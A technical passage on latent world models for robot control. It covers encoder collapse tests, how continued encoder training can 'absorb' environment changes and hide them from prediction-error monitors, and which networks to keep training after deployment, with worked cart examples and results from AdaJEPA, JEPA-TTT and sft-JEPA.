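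Training data can also cause a predictor to ignore actions. When Radha and Goktas trained their own model on recorded futures, the action-dependent part of its predictor was only about 3% as large as the rest. When they used a simulator to generate futures for freshly sampled actions, the two parts were equally large. Varied actions matter in the held-out set too. If the agent always acts the same way in a given situation, a predictor can infer the action from the image, and shuffling the actions may have little effect even though the encoder is healthy.

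### Where published audits draw the line

Radha and Goktas count a run as failed if the probe's R² is below 0.05 or the effective rank is below 2. Both criteria mattered. An MLP encoder (a simple feedforward network) failed because its average R² was only 0.018, even though its effective rank was not especially low. A GRU encoder (a recurrent network) failed mainly because of low rank. Its average R² was 0.193, with large differences between seeds. The thresholds are lenient, since an encoder that explains 6% of a variable's variance would pass the probe test.

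Xu and colleagues use no labels. They applied their low-rank boundary, 5% of the variance outside the 32 strongest directions, to 84 checkpoints from 42 training runs. On two tasks, the encoder touched or crossed the boundary at some checkpoints, yet the robot policy's best checkpoints succeeded 96.7% and 92.5% of the time on those tasks. Crossing the boundary is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof that the encoder is useless. (For a latent with 32 numbers or fewer, the measure is always zero.)

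Sun and colleagues classify runs by the share of the energy that comes from differences between observations. A run is collapsed if this share is below 5% and degraded if it is between 5% and 50%. A run above 50% counts as over-regularised if it succeeds in less than 30% of the control tests. Seven runs in their ablations were over-regularised. Their latents varied, so measuring the spread of the latents would not have revealed the poor control.

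The three sets of criteria can classify the same encoder differently. The encoder that collapsed when Xu and colleagues removed the action loss easily passes Radha and Goktas's rank test but falls far below Xu and colleagues' own boundary. Differences between observations made up 8% of its energy, which counts as degraded but not collapsed under Sun and colleagues' criteria.

### Repeating the tests

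Encoders can collapse early in training and then recover, as they partly did in the four runs that Xu and colleagues tracked. In one set of ten LeWorldModel runs by Sun and colleagues, the median share of energy in differences between observations was 3.9% after one epoch, which would count as collapsed, but all ten runs were above 5% by the end of the second epoch.

A representation can also pass a collapse test and collapse later. In the five repeated runs by Dinh and Vo, the effective rank was very low for about five epochs, rose sharply between epochs 6 and 9, and fell back to nearly 1 by epochs 12 to 15. A single test at epoch 8 would have missed the later collapse.

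The tests should therefore run at several points during training and again on the exact weights that the monitor will use. Testing the exact weights matters when deployment uses an average of recent weights, as in JEPA Policy, because the averaged encoder can differ from the latest one.

The numerical limits in the table below are conventions of the named papers. The other warning signs require comparison with a baseline or a healthy model.

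| Test | Warning value | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per dimension | All near zero, or less than 5% of the energy in differences between observations (the limit in Sun and colleagues) | Complete collapse, or a large offset shared by all latents |
| Effective rank | Below 2 (the limit in Radha and Goktas), or a steep fall on held-out data | Dimensional collapse |
| Variance outside the 32 strongest directions | Below 5% (the limit in Xu and colleagues) | Dimensional collapse, or an environment with few changing features |
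| Normalised error | Near or above 1 | A predictor no better than the average latent |
| Copy baseline | Trained predictor not clearly better than copying | Selective collapse onto slow features, or images too close in time |
| Linear probe | R² below 0.05 (the limit in Radha and Goktas), or no better than an untrained encoder | Loss of that variable, or a nonlinear encoding of it |
| Shuffled actions | Little or no rise in error | Loss of the features that the agent controls, or a predictor that ignores actions |

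## How an encoder that keeps training absorbs a change

An encoder that keeps training can pass every collapse test at deployment and still make a monitor unreliable later. When the environment changes, the prediction error jumps, and training then brings it back down. The error can fall because the predictor learns the new dynamics, or because the encoder remaps the observations to fit the old predictor, which is called absorption. The monitor shows the same low error in both cases.

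The small worked examples below show which changes an encoder can absorb and which training rules lead it to absorb them. They are illustrations, not published findings.

### Reversed controls

Suppose a cart is at position s. At each step it keeps 90% of its distance from the centre and moves by the push a, so s′ = 0.9s + a. The encoder outputs z = ws with w = 1, and a frozen predictor forecasts the next latent as 0.9z + a. Then someone reconnects the motor backwards, so the cart follows s′ = 0.9s − a.

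At s = 2 and a = 1, the forecast is 2.8 but the cart moves to 0.8, so the squared error is 4. For any other w, the forecast is 0.9ws + a and the target is 0.9ws − wa, which gives

squared error = (1 + w)² · a²

At w = −1 the encoder gives each position the wrong sign, and the old predictor fits the new cart with zero error for every position and every push.

Whether training takes w from 1 to −1 depends on the gradient rule. If positions and pushes are independent and both average zero, the average loss is (1 + w)² · var(a). This decreases all the way from w = 1 to w = −1, so a full gradient takes w to −1. On the way, w passes through 0, where every position has the same latent. The error there is a quarter of its value just after the change, so error can fall smoothly even as the representation passes through complete collapse.

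With a stop-gradient, training can lower the error only by changing the forecast, and w affects the forecast only through the term 0.9ws. The gradient for w is proportional to (1 + w) times the average of s·a. That average is zero when positions and pushes are independent, so w stays at 1 and the error stays high.

An agent that acts on what it sees breaks this independence. If it tends to push the cart away from the centre, the average of s·a is positive and w moves towards −1 even with a stop-gradient. If it tends to push the cart back to the centre, w moves the other way and the error grows. So the agent's policy can determine whether the encoder absorbs the change.

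### When the predictor learns too

The predictor usually trains as well. If it forecasts 0.9z + qa, with q starting at 1, the squared error becomes (q + w)² · a², so training can stop at any values of q and w where q = −w.

| What trains | Final w | Final q | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, full gradient | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder and predictor at equal rates, full gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
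| Encoder and predictor, stop-gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Predictor only | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under a full gradient, w and q have the same slope, so they share the correction in proportion to their learning rates. At equal rates, each falls by 1 and the model collapses completely. If the predictor learns 50 times faster than the encoder, w ends at about 0.96 and the predictor makes nearly all of the correction. Wang and colleagues use this ratio in AdaJEPA, with learning rates of 0.0005 for the predictor and 0.00001 for the encoder. Their default update also has a stop-gradient, and a layer of a deep network is not directly comparable to a single weight, but a slow encoder should limit absorption there too.

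Absorption need not harm the agent. Suppose the cart is at 2 and the goal is 3. The flipped encoder outputs −2 and −3, and under the old predictor a push of −1.2 takes the first latent to the second. The real cart moves to 1.8 + 1.2 = 3, as intended. But if an engineer saved the goal as the latent 3 before the change, the planner chooses a push of 4.8 and the cart ends up at −3. The same mismatch affects anything else fitted to the old latents, such as a reward model or a probe, because the new latents have the opposite sign.

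### Changed damping

A second cart receives no pushes. It follows s′ = 0.9s until its damping increases, and then it follows s′ = 0.5s. The frozen predictor still multiplies the latent by 0.9. Flipping the sign of w doesn't help, because 0.9w equals 0.5w only at w = 0.

Training can still make the raw error fall. Suppose training repeatedly fits the encoder to a fixed target network, using a stop-gradient, and then copies the encoder into the target network. If the target network has weight w, the best new encoder weight is (0.5/0.9)w, so each cycle multiplies the latents by 0.556. The table is for positions with an average of zero and an average s² of 1.

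| Cycle | Encoder weight w | Raw error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.049 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.015 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.0047 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.0015 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.0005 | 0.64 |

The constant normalised error shows that the predictor has learned nothing. An engineer who watched only the raw error would wrongly conclude that the model had recovered almost completely. A slow EMA target would only delay the fall in raw error.

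If the damping factor instead rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the predictor stays at 0.5, each cycle multiplies the latents by 1.8. The raw error starts at the same 0.16 but reaches about 57 after five cycles, while the normalised error stays at 0.20. A monitor based on raw error would therefore stop detecting the first change and greatly overstate the size of the second.

### Why the stop-gradient guarantee lapses

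These latents shrink despite the stop-gradient because the guarantee that Tang and colleagues proved holds only when the predictor is optimal. The optimal predictor weight is 0.9 before the damping change and 0.5 after it, so the predictor stops being optimal at the step when the environment changes.

The earlier equation for a single weight, d(w²)/dt = −2p · ∂L/∂p, gives the speed of the shrinking. With the predictor weight p at 0.9, the change raises ∂L/∂p from zero to 2(0.9 − 0.5)w² = 0.8w², so

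d(w²)/dt = −1.44w²

At a learning rate of 0.01, the latents halve roughly every 96 updates. An engineer who checks the monitor once a day could miss the whole episode.

The shrinking stops if the predictor catches up in time. If the predictor learns at r times the encoder's rate, training in small steps keeps r·w² − p² constant, which determines where both weights end up.

| Predictor's rate relative to the encoder's, r | Final predictor weight | Final encoder weight | Raw error from a later slip, relative to before the change |
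|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0% |

In the first three rows, the predictor learns the new damping. But at equal rates the latents permanently lose a third of their scale, so the next unexpected slip of the cart will produce less than half the raw error it would have produced before. Below a ratio of 0.56, the latents vanish before the predictor finishes learning.

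### How an action can hold the scale

Pushes change the result. Suppose that the cart follows s′ = 0.9s + a before the change and s′ = 0.5s + a afterwards, and that the predictor stays frozen at 0.9z + a. If positions and pushes are independent with a variance of 1, the average loss is

0.16w² + (1 − w)²

The second term appears because the predictor adds the full push to every forecast. If the encoder shrinks its latents, that push is too large for them. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.138 at w = 0.86, so a full gradient shrinks the latents by 14% and stops there, with most of the error still visible.

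A stop-gradient removes this protection. The push enters the forecast without passing through the encoder, so it does not affect w, and each cycle still multiplies the latents by 0.556. The action does make the shrinkage visible, because the raw error rises from 0.16 to about 0.90 over five cycles instead of falling.

A full gradient was the more dangerous rule for the reversed controls and the safer one here. Neither rule protects a monitor in general.

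### Which changes an encoder can absorb

The same reasoning extends to states with many variables. Let s be a vector, and choose coordinates in which the original encoder outputs s itself. The frozen predictor multiplies the latent by a matrix P, which describes the old dynamics. After the change, the state follows s′ = Bs. If the encoder now outputs Ws, the forecast is PWs and the target is WBs. They agree for every state exactly when

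WB = PW

If W is invertible, this condition is equivalent to B = W⁻¹PW, which means that B and P are similar matrices. An encoder can therefore absorb the change without losing information only if B and P are similar. Similar matrices have the same eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it only stretches, shrinks or flips.

An encoder that loses information can absorb a change in more ways. A non-zero W exists if and only if B and P share an eigenvalue. For example, a robot might have two joints at angles x and y, with each step originally multiplying x by 0.9 and y by 0.5.

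| New factors for x and y | Encoder output that fits the old predictor | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | (y, x) | None |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | (x, 0) | The joint that changed |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | (0, 0) only | Everything |

In the first row, the joints have swapped friction, and the encoder absorbs the change by swapping their places in the latent. The second row is worse for a monitor because the encoder reaches zero error by dropping the only joint that behaves differently.

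Actions add a second condition. If a push a moved the state by Ca before the change and moves it by Da now, the encoder must also satisfy WD = C. This rules out complete collapse as an exact fit whenever C is nonzero. For the reversed controls, the condition is −w = 1, so w = −1. For the changed damping with pushes, it requires w = 1 while the first condition requires w = 0, so no linear encoder can absorb the change exactly.

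The condition also implies that an encoder can drift when nothing in the environment has changed. Even with a frozen predictor, the encoder can move to any W with WP = PW. For the cart without pushes, every value of w satisfies this equation, so the scale of the latents can change while the error stays at zero.

Deep encoders can absorb a change more easily because they are nonlinear. In the example of the cart without pushes, the damping factor went from 0.9 to 0.5. If the encoder outputs |s|^0.152 with the sign of s, halving s multiplies the latent by 0.5^0.152 = 0.9, so positions 1, 0.5 and 0.25 get the latents 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The frozen predictor's raw and normalised errors are then both zero, and the encoder still distinguishes every position. The eigenvalues differ, but the eigenvalue test applies only to linear encoders.

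Varied pushes rule out this remapping too. When the cart starts at the centre, a push of a moves it to position a, and the predictor forecasts a latent of a. For the forecasts to be right, the latent of every reachable position must equal the position itself, and an encoder like that doesn't fit the new damping. When an agent's actions vary, its encoder can most easily absorb changes that amount to relabelling its states, such as reversed or rotated controls.

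### Whether training gets there

Training may not find an encoder that absorbs a change, even if one exists. In the reversed-controls example, w = −1 is an exact solution from the start, but training with a stop-gradient and independent pushes never moves w towards it.

A regulariser can also prevent the sign flip if it is weighted heavily enough and training takes small steps. SIGReg and VICReg give w = 1 and w = −1 the same score, but they penalise the values in between, where the latents have too little variance.

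In two dimensions there is a way round. Take the puck from the earlier examples, whose position (x, y) moves by the push (a, b), and suppose that both controls are reversed. Turning all the latents through 180° absorbs the change. If the encoder turns them gradually through an angle θ and the predictor stays frozen, the squared error is

2(1 + cos θ) · (a² + b²)

For a push of length 1, the error falls steadily from 4 at 0° of rotation to 2 at 90° and 0 at 180°. If the latents have a standard Gaussian distribution, their variance, covariances, effective rank and SIGReg penalty stay the same throughout. The slope is zero at 0°, but any small disturbance in training can start the rotation under a full gradient. If only one control is reversed, a linear encoder with two outputs needs a reflection, which it can't reach in small steps without losing a direction on the way.

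A probe refitted after the rotation would find the puck's position as easily as before. A probe fitted before the change and left alone would place the puck on the wrong side of the centre, so old probes detect this kind of drift better than new ones.

### Stable features in curiosity research

Researchers who used prediction error as a reward encountered the problem of changing features years ago. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the agent's reward is a forward model's error in predicting the features of the next image. An inverse-dynamics model is still learning those features, so the reward for the same event can change when the features do.

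Burda and colleagues explicitly wanted features that are compact, sufficient (they keep the important information) and stable (they don't change during training). They classify pixels and fixed random features as stable, and inverse-dynamics features and those of a variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild images) as unstable. They suggest that random features worked well partly because the forward model's target stayed fixed.

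Random features are stable, but agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more reward in 55% of the Atari games, and the learned features appeared to transfer better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Pre-training the features and then freezing them would give some of the benefits of both, but Burda and colleagues warn that data from random actions mainly cover the area around the agent's starting point.

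They also divided the rewards by a running estimate of the spread of their discounted sums, which keeps the rewards on a steady scale for the learning algorithm. A monitor should not copy this step, because a lasting rise in error also raises the divisor, and the reading then falls back towards its old level even if the encoder and predictor are frozen.

These experiments support the idea that fixed features give steadier rewards, but they don't measure absorption, because they compare game scores under rules that stay the same throughout. Random and learned features also contain different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability.

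### Evidence from models that adapt

No published experiment appears to have measured absorption directly, by changing an environment's dynamics and calculating how much of the later fall in error came from the encoder. Several studies of adapting agents provide partial evidence.

Prediction error can fall a lot without the encoder absorbing any of the change. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics of four simulated tasks in eight ways and let only the predictor learn. After 500 episodes, the latent error five model steps ahead had fallen by an average of 83%. They measured it on fixed trajectories with a frozen encoder, so the targets stayed the same and the whole improvement came from the predictor. One of the changes rotated the agent's actions in PushT, much like the puck's reversed controls. The error comparison doesn't include a trainable encoder, so we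 can't tell from it how much one would have absorbed.

AdaJEPA trains both networks, but Wang and colleagues do not report how much each contributes to the fall in prediction error. They trained a decoder on the original latents, and it could still draw recognisable scenes from the adapted model's predictions. It sometimes drew a red block as grey, the colour in the training data, or an unfamiliar shape as a similar familiar one. The recognisable scenes suggest that the latents stayed close to their original range. They are weaker evidence that each latent kept its meaning, because a decoder given a flipped latent would also draw a normal cart, but in the wrong place. Each episode starts from the original model, so drift has little time to build up.

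Yang, Ze and Xu (2023) used the mechanism behind absorption on purpose in *MoVie*. They moved an agent's camera, froze its latent dynamics model and trained the encoder to reduce the prediction error. The physics had not changed, so the frozen model was still accurate, and the encoder had to learn to map the new images to the latents that the same states had before the camera moved. Averaged over four kinds of camera change, success rose from 28% to 52% on tasks with a robot arm and from 21% to 53% on tasks with a robot hand. Part of the gain came from extra layers that shift and stretch the image before the encoder processes it.

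When Yang and colleagues also trained the dynamics model, average performance was worse than with a frozen one on all five tasks where they tried it. In a hammering task, for example, success averaged 6% instead of 32%. Training an encoder against a fixed predictor can thus move it towards useful latents. After a change in physics, the same training would move the encoder towards latents that hide the change, although *MoVie* does not test this case.

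Encoder training against a frozen predictor can also go wrong. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapted an encoder to new backgrounds, colours and camera positions. Its loss combined the error of frozen forward and inverse models with a term that pushed the overall distribution of the latents towards the one recorded before the change. The table shows the average reward per episode across nine simulated control tasks.

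| Change | No adaptation | Prediction losses only | Distribution matching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 176 | 615 | 602 |
| Colours | 234 | 117 | 534 | 536 |
| Camera position | 345 | 208 | 407 | 417 |

Agents adapted with the prediction losses alone earned lower rewards than agents with no adaptation, even though an encoder that restored the old latents would have achieved low losses. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the new latents were too far from anything the frozen models had seen, so the gradients were unhelpful. The table reports rewards rather than prediction error, so we can't tell from it whether the encoder lowered the error in a misleading way or failed to lower it.

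### Separating absorption from learning

An engineer could measure absorption by saving the encoder and predictor from before the change and combining them with the adapted ones. The table gives each combination's squared error on transitions recorded after the change, for the cart with reversed controls and a push of 1.

| Encoder | Predictor | Error if the encoder absorbed the change | Error if the predictor learned it |
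|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4 | 4 |
| New | Old | 0 | 4 |
| Old | New | 4 | 0 |
| New | New | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle rows distinguish between the explanations. Each error must be divided by the variance of its own targets, because the new encoder may have shrunk its latents, as in the damping example.

Both middle rows can also show high errors while the last row is zero. This happens if the encoder and predictor have moved to new coordinates together. To check for this, the engineer can run the old and new encoders on the same saved images and fit a linear map from the old latents to the new ones. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang et al.) uses this method to compare separately trained models. The fitted map is the identity for an encoder that hasn't moved and −1 for the flipped cart encoder.

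## Choosing which parts keep learning after deployment

An agent usually has to keep learning when its environment changes, and the engineer has to decide which of the agent's networks to keep training. If only the predictor trains, each image keeps the same latent, so the encoder cannot compensate for the change. But a frozen encoder cannot correct its mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on.

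Three world models published in 2026 differ in which parts keep learning after deployment. In all three, the planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, the agent executes only the first five actions (one chunk), and the planner searches again from the new image. Each chunk also provides a training example, because the new image shows what the predictor should have forecast.

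### Three designs

AdaJEPA, by Wang and colleagues, updates the predictor's last block and the encoder's last stage with one gradient step after each chunk. When the episode ends, it restores the original weights and discards the stored transitions.

JEPA-TTT, by Zhang and colleagues, freezes the encoder and trains the whole predictor. The agent has no goal image, so the planner scores predicted latents with a reward head, a small network that estimates the task score from a latent. The reward head learns from labelled images before deployment and then stays frozen. JEPA-TTT stores all its experience in a growing buffer and takes one gradient step for every 64 new examples. The predictor's weights and the buffer carry over between episodes.

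*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two schedules in a model called sft-JEPA. The encoder stays frozen, and two learners adjust the predictor. The fast learner takes five gradient steps on the predictor's last block after each chunk and resets after every episode. The slow learner trains small matrices (LoRA) added to all of the predictor's linear layers. It takes two steps after each episode, on examples from all past episodes, and never resets.

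### The case for moving the encoder

Wang and colleagues compared updates to different layers under four types of change. Updating only the predictor worked about as well as updating both networks for new block shapes, but less well for visual changes and new maze layouts. They argue that visual and layout changes affect the latents themselves, and that the predictor alone cannot fully correct for this.

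For example, suppose a blurred lens makes the encoder output half of a cart's position. The predictor can learn that pushes now move the latent half as far. But if the goal image was taken before the blur and shows the cart at position 3, the goal latent is still 3. The cart now reaches that latent at position 6, so the agent overshoots even though its forecasts are perfect. Adapting the encoder or taking a new goal image can fix this.

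Updating the encoder helps with some visual changes more than others. AdaJEPA clearly improved planning under blur, noise and dim light, but it helped only modestly when the pushed block or the fixed reference block turned red. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on colour to tell the two blocks apart.

The evidence from maze layouts is weaker than it first appears. With a planner that samples candidate actions, AdaJEPA's default update raised success on unseen mazes from 49.3% to 55.3%. Training the predictor's first block instead of its last, with the same encoder update, raised it to 70.7%, so the choice of predictor layer made a large difference. Niu and colleagues later tested the same released model with a frozen encoder and reached 74.7% with sft-JEPA. This comparison does not isolate the encoder, because sft-JEPA also learns across episodes and each maze came up about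 30 times, but it does show that an agent can learn new layouts with a fixed encoder.

The case for updating the encoder still stands for visual changes, because neither JEPA-TTT nor sft-JEPA was tested on blur, lighting or colour. In the closest test, a model trained on real robot videos was used to plan in simulated kitchens. With the encoder frozen, sft-JEPA raised average success on two tasks from 16.7% to 41.7%. The encoder came from a separate, pretrained vision model, which may have made it less sensitive to the change in appearance.

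### The case for freezing it

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the encoder. The targets stay the same while the predictor trains, and the reward head still scores each latent the same way. Any improvement in planning must therefore come from better forecasts.

The latent space did not change, so absorption cannot explain JEPA-TTT's 83% average fall in prediction error. The reductions ranged from 45% to 99% across the eight changes in dynamics. One of these changes delayed a robot arm's commands by one step and swapped their axes.

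The average planning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.267 to 0.678, a gain of 153%. This figure uses the best of ten evaluations for each change. The average score over the whole run rose by 113%.

How much the error fell was a poor guide to how much planning improved. In one PushT test, the block moved at right angles to its normal direction whenever the agent pushed it. The error fell by only 45%, the smallest reduction of the eight, but the score rose from 0.127 to 0.619. In one TwoRoom test, the error fell by 89%, but the score rose less, from 0.557 to 0.799. The TwoRoom agent had less room to improve, because a model trained from scratch on the new dynamics also scored 0.799.

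Zhang and colleagues also ran AdaJEPA on these eight changes. The average score was 0.297 with the encoder's last stage trainable and 0.299 with it frozen, so training that stage brought no overall benefit when only the dynamics had changed.

### An error shared by every action

Even with a frozen encoder, a fall in error does not show that the predictor has relearned what the actions do. Niu and colleagues tested this with a probe on PushObj, a version of PushT with several block shapes. At each planning step, they reset the simulator to the same state nine times and executed a different action chunk each time. For each chunk a, they calculated

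e(a) = predicted latent − actual latent

As in the work of Min and colleagues, the error splits into a common part and an action-dependent part. The common part, called the offset, is the average of the nine errors. If n is the number of chunks, the sizes of the two parts are

action-dependent energy = Σ ‖e(a) − offset‖² / (n − 1)

offset energy = ‖offset‖² − action-dependent energy / n

The subtraction in the second line corrects for the small number of chunks. The two energies add up to the mean squared error.

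Suppose a cart at position s moves by the push a, so its next position is s + a. Then the track tilts, adding 1 to every move, and the motor loses half its strength, so the next position is s + 0.5a + 1. The old predictor still forecasts s + a.

| Push | Error | Offset | Action-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Adding 1 to every forecast removes the offset and cuts the mean squared error by 86%, from 1.167 to 0.167. The predictor still overstates the strength of every push by a factor of two.

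An error shared by all actions can change which one the planner chooses, even though it leaves the differences between their forecasts unchanged. The planner ranks actions by how close their forecasts come to the goal, so a shared error has the same effect as moving the goal. Suppose the cart is at 2 and the goal is at 3. With the old predictor, the planner chooses a push of 1, which takes the cart to 3.5. With the offset corrected, it chooses no push, and the tilt carries the cart to 3. If the cart starts at 0, the planner with the corrected predictor chooses a push of 2, which takes the cart only to 2, but the next plan then brings it to 3. Replanning can make up for some of the error that remains.

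In these tests, AdaJEPA reduced error mainly by correcting the offset. On a block shape absent from training, it cut the offset energy to 46% of its original value but the action-dependent energy only to 93%. The offset made up 79% of the original error on this shape, so it accounted for about 97% of the total reduction.

These figures were computed in AdaJEPA's own latent space, which had shifted slightly. In the original latent space, the ratios were 0.49 and 0.96. The small difference suggests that absorption contributed little.

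Niu and colleagues then tested how much the offset matters for planning. They used a version of AdaJEPA that updates only the predictor and measured how far its update shifted the forecasts on average across a fixed set of actions. The table shows planning success.

| Model used for planning | Seen shape | Unseen shape |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Predictor-only AdaJEPA | 82.7% | 47.3% |
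| Predictor-only AdaJEPA without the shared shift | 47.3% | 22.7% |
| Frozen model plus the shared shift | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Frozen model with its average recent error subtracted | 72.0% | 40.7% |

Adding the shared shift to the frozen model recovered 91% of the planning gain, averaged over the two shapes. Removing the shift eliminated the gain. The method in the last row achieves more than two-thirds of the gain without any training, using only a single correction vector recalculated after each chunk.

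The error can therefore fall and planning can improve greatly even if the predictor has not relearned the effects of actions. How much an offset correction helps depends on the change. If a cart's controls are reversed, the error for a push a is 2a, which averages to zero over equal pushes in opposite directions, so there is no offset to correct. This may be why AdaJEPA achieved so little in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where most of the changes altered the effects of commands.

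The probe needs a simulator that can return to the same state. On a real robot, an engineer could approximate the probe by fitting a line to recorded errors as a function of the action. In the tilted-track example, the line is e = 0.5a − 1. Its intercept gives the offset, and its slope gives the error in the effect of a push. This works only if the actions vary independently of the state.

### What to keep between episodes

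An offset correction from one episode can be harmful in the next. Niu and colleagues saved the correction vector from the end of one episode and used it throughout the next. Reusing the vector roughly doubled the offset energy, and planning success fell below the frozen model's on both shapes. The saved vector was almost at right angles to the correct one for the new episode.

The offset depends on the state, and consecutive episodes rarely visit the same states. But similar states have similar offsets, even in different episodes, so a predictor that learns from many episodes can predict the right correction from its input. After training on 100 episodes, the slow learner alone reduced the offset energy on new episodes with the unseen shape to 42% of its original value.

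Reducing the action-dependent error also takes many episodes, since an agent tries only one action in each state it visits. For the unseen shape, this error was still 0.99 of its original value after the slow learner trained on 10 episodes, and 0.82 after 100. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount of training. With 200 gradient steps in both cases, a learner trained on 100 episodes had 23% less action-dependent error than one trained on a single episode.

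The next table compares the designs that Niu and colleagues tested. Its version of JEPA-TTT updates after every chunk, much more often than the original. In the last two rows, a robot arm manipulates household objects, and all the methods keep the encoder frozen.

| Test | Frozen model | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT, frequent updates | sft-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shapes seen in training | 45.2% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 83.7% |
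| New block shapes | 31.3% | 52.9% | 58.1% | 70.7% |
| New mazes | 54.0% | 56.7% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Arm commands rotated by a fixed 60° | 22.0% | 40.7% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Worn arm, with a new rotation each episode | 23.3% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 46.7% |

Keeping what the predictor has learned helps most when the same mazes or the same rotation recur. Frequent updates that persist bring no benefit when the rotation changes every episode. In a matched test on the eight lasting changes in dynamics, Zhang and colleagues found that the best score averaged 0.729 when learning persisted and 0.289 when it was reset every episode.

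When Niu and colleagues stopped resetting the fast learner in sft-JEPA, success fell by about 16 points across the block shapes but rose by 3 to 6 points in the new mazes, depending on the planner. They recommend resetting by default because an engineer generally won't know in advance how much of the error is specific to a single episode.

Persistent learning also carries a risk when the dynamics have not changed. Zhang and colleagues kept training the predictor for 500 episodes under the original dynamics. The average score over the run stayed about the same across the four tasks, but it rose from 0.27 to 0.32 on PushT and fell from 1.00 to 0.94 on Reacher. The team did not test what happens if the dynamics change and later return to normal, so an engineer should keep the original weights.

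### One step without a stop-gradient

AdaJEPA's default update uses a stop-gradient to guard against collapse. Wang and colleagues report that removing it hardly affected planning when they updated only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, for one gradient step. They suggest that such a restricted update already limits collapse.

The size of the steps supports this explanation. AdaJEPA restarts its optimiser, Adam, before each update, and Adam's first step moves a weight by no more than the learning rate, which is 0.00001 for the encoder. An episode has at most 20 updates, so no encoder weight can move by more than 0.0002 before the reset.

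The result is weak evidence about longer training. An agent that updates once a second and never resets would take 86,400 steps in a day, so its weights could move more than 4,000 times as far. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder could keep shrinking the latents throughout. Updating more layers would also give it more ways to discard information. Because the experiment measured planning success, a small loss of variance in the latents could have gone unnoticed. An agent whose encoder keeps learning for a long time therefore needs repeated tests for collapse and more protection than a stop-gradient alone.

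### What breaks when latents move

As the cart with reversed controls showed, saved goals, reward models and probes can stop working once the encoder changes.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) describes TeLAPA, which trains an agent on a sequence of grid-world tasks and saves up to 384 policies for each task. An encoder turns recorded episodes of each policy into a latent that describes its behaviour. For a new task, TeLAPA uses the distances between these latents to pick a varied set of old policies to try. If the encoder has changed since some of the latents were computed, the distances partly reflect that change rather than differences in behaviour.

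After each task, TeLAPA therefore updates the encoder and the stored latents together:

1. Keep a set of past episodes as anchors, and save a frozen copy of the current encoder.
2. Train the encoder on old and new episodes, with a penalty if its latents for the anchors differ from the frozen copy's in direction or length.
3. Recalculate the scaling applied to all latents.
4. Run the saved episodes of every stored policy through the new encoder and replace the old latents.

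TeLAPA's average success rate was 0.706, compared with 0.507 for a version with a fixed encoder and no re-encoding. This supports letting the encoder learn in that setting, but it doesn't show how much the re-encoding contributed. Measuring that would require a version that updates the encoder but leaves the old latents in place.

The anchor penalty slows drift but doesn't stop it. TeLAPA makes a new frozen copy after each task, so small changes can add up. If the latents rotated by 2° in the same direction with each task, they would have turned by 90° after 45 tasks.

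Re-encoding also requires keeping the original observations. A 224 × 224 colour image takes up 150,528 bytes uncompressed, about 200 times as much as a latent of 384 numbers at two bytes each. Because its encoder is frozen, sft-JEPA only needs to store latents and actions, and its buffer took up about 7 megabytes after 150 episodes of PushObj.

| Item | What goes wrong when the latents move | Repair |
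|---|---|---|
| Stored latents | Distances mix old and new coordinates | Re-encode the saved observations |
| Goal latent | The planner aims for the wrong state | Keep the goal image and encode it again before each plan |
| Reward head or probe | The same latent now describes a different state | Refit it on saved images with their labels |
| Alarm threshold | The same event produces a different error | Take readings from a separate frozen copy |

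The threshold is the hardest of these to repair. If the latents shrink, an alarm threshold set for the old scale misses events it would have caught before. Rescaling the threshold would correct for uniform shrinkage, but not for a predictor that is also learning. JEPA-TTT has the same problem even though its latents stay fixed, because its error falls as the predictor adapts.

### Choosing by type of change and aim

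The table gives a starting point for each situation. If the type of change is unknown but the images look familiar, sft-JEPA's combination of a fast learner that resets and a slow one that persists has the best support so far. No published test of the three designs covers a lasting change in both appearance and dynamics, so the recommendation for that case is more tentative.

| Change | Aim | Let these parts learn | Keep these parts fixed | Between episodes |
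|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change in dynamics, such as rotated controls | Plan well over many episodes | The whole predictor | Encoder and reward head | Keep the learning and a copy of the original weights |
| Dynamics that differ in each episode, such as a varying load | Plan well within the episode | The predictor's last block | Encoder and reward head | Reset |
| New object shapes | Plan well at once and improve over time | A fast and a slow learner in the predictor | Encoder | Reset only the fast learner |
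| New layouts that recur | Learn the layouts | The predictor, including its first layers | Encoder, at least at first | Keep the learning |
| Blur, noise or dim light, with the same dynamics | Restore useful latents | The encoder's last layers, with a low learning rate | Most of the encoder, and the predictor if its forecasts were accurate before | Reset, and re-encode goals after each update |
| Change in both appearance and dynamics | Recover performance | The predictor first, then the encoder's last layers if needed | Saved copies of both original networks | Reset the encoder, and test for collapse and absorption |
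| Any change | Detect that it has happened | Nothing in the monitor | A separate encoder and predictor | Never update them |

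## Building a frozen-encoder monitor

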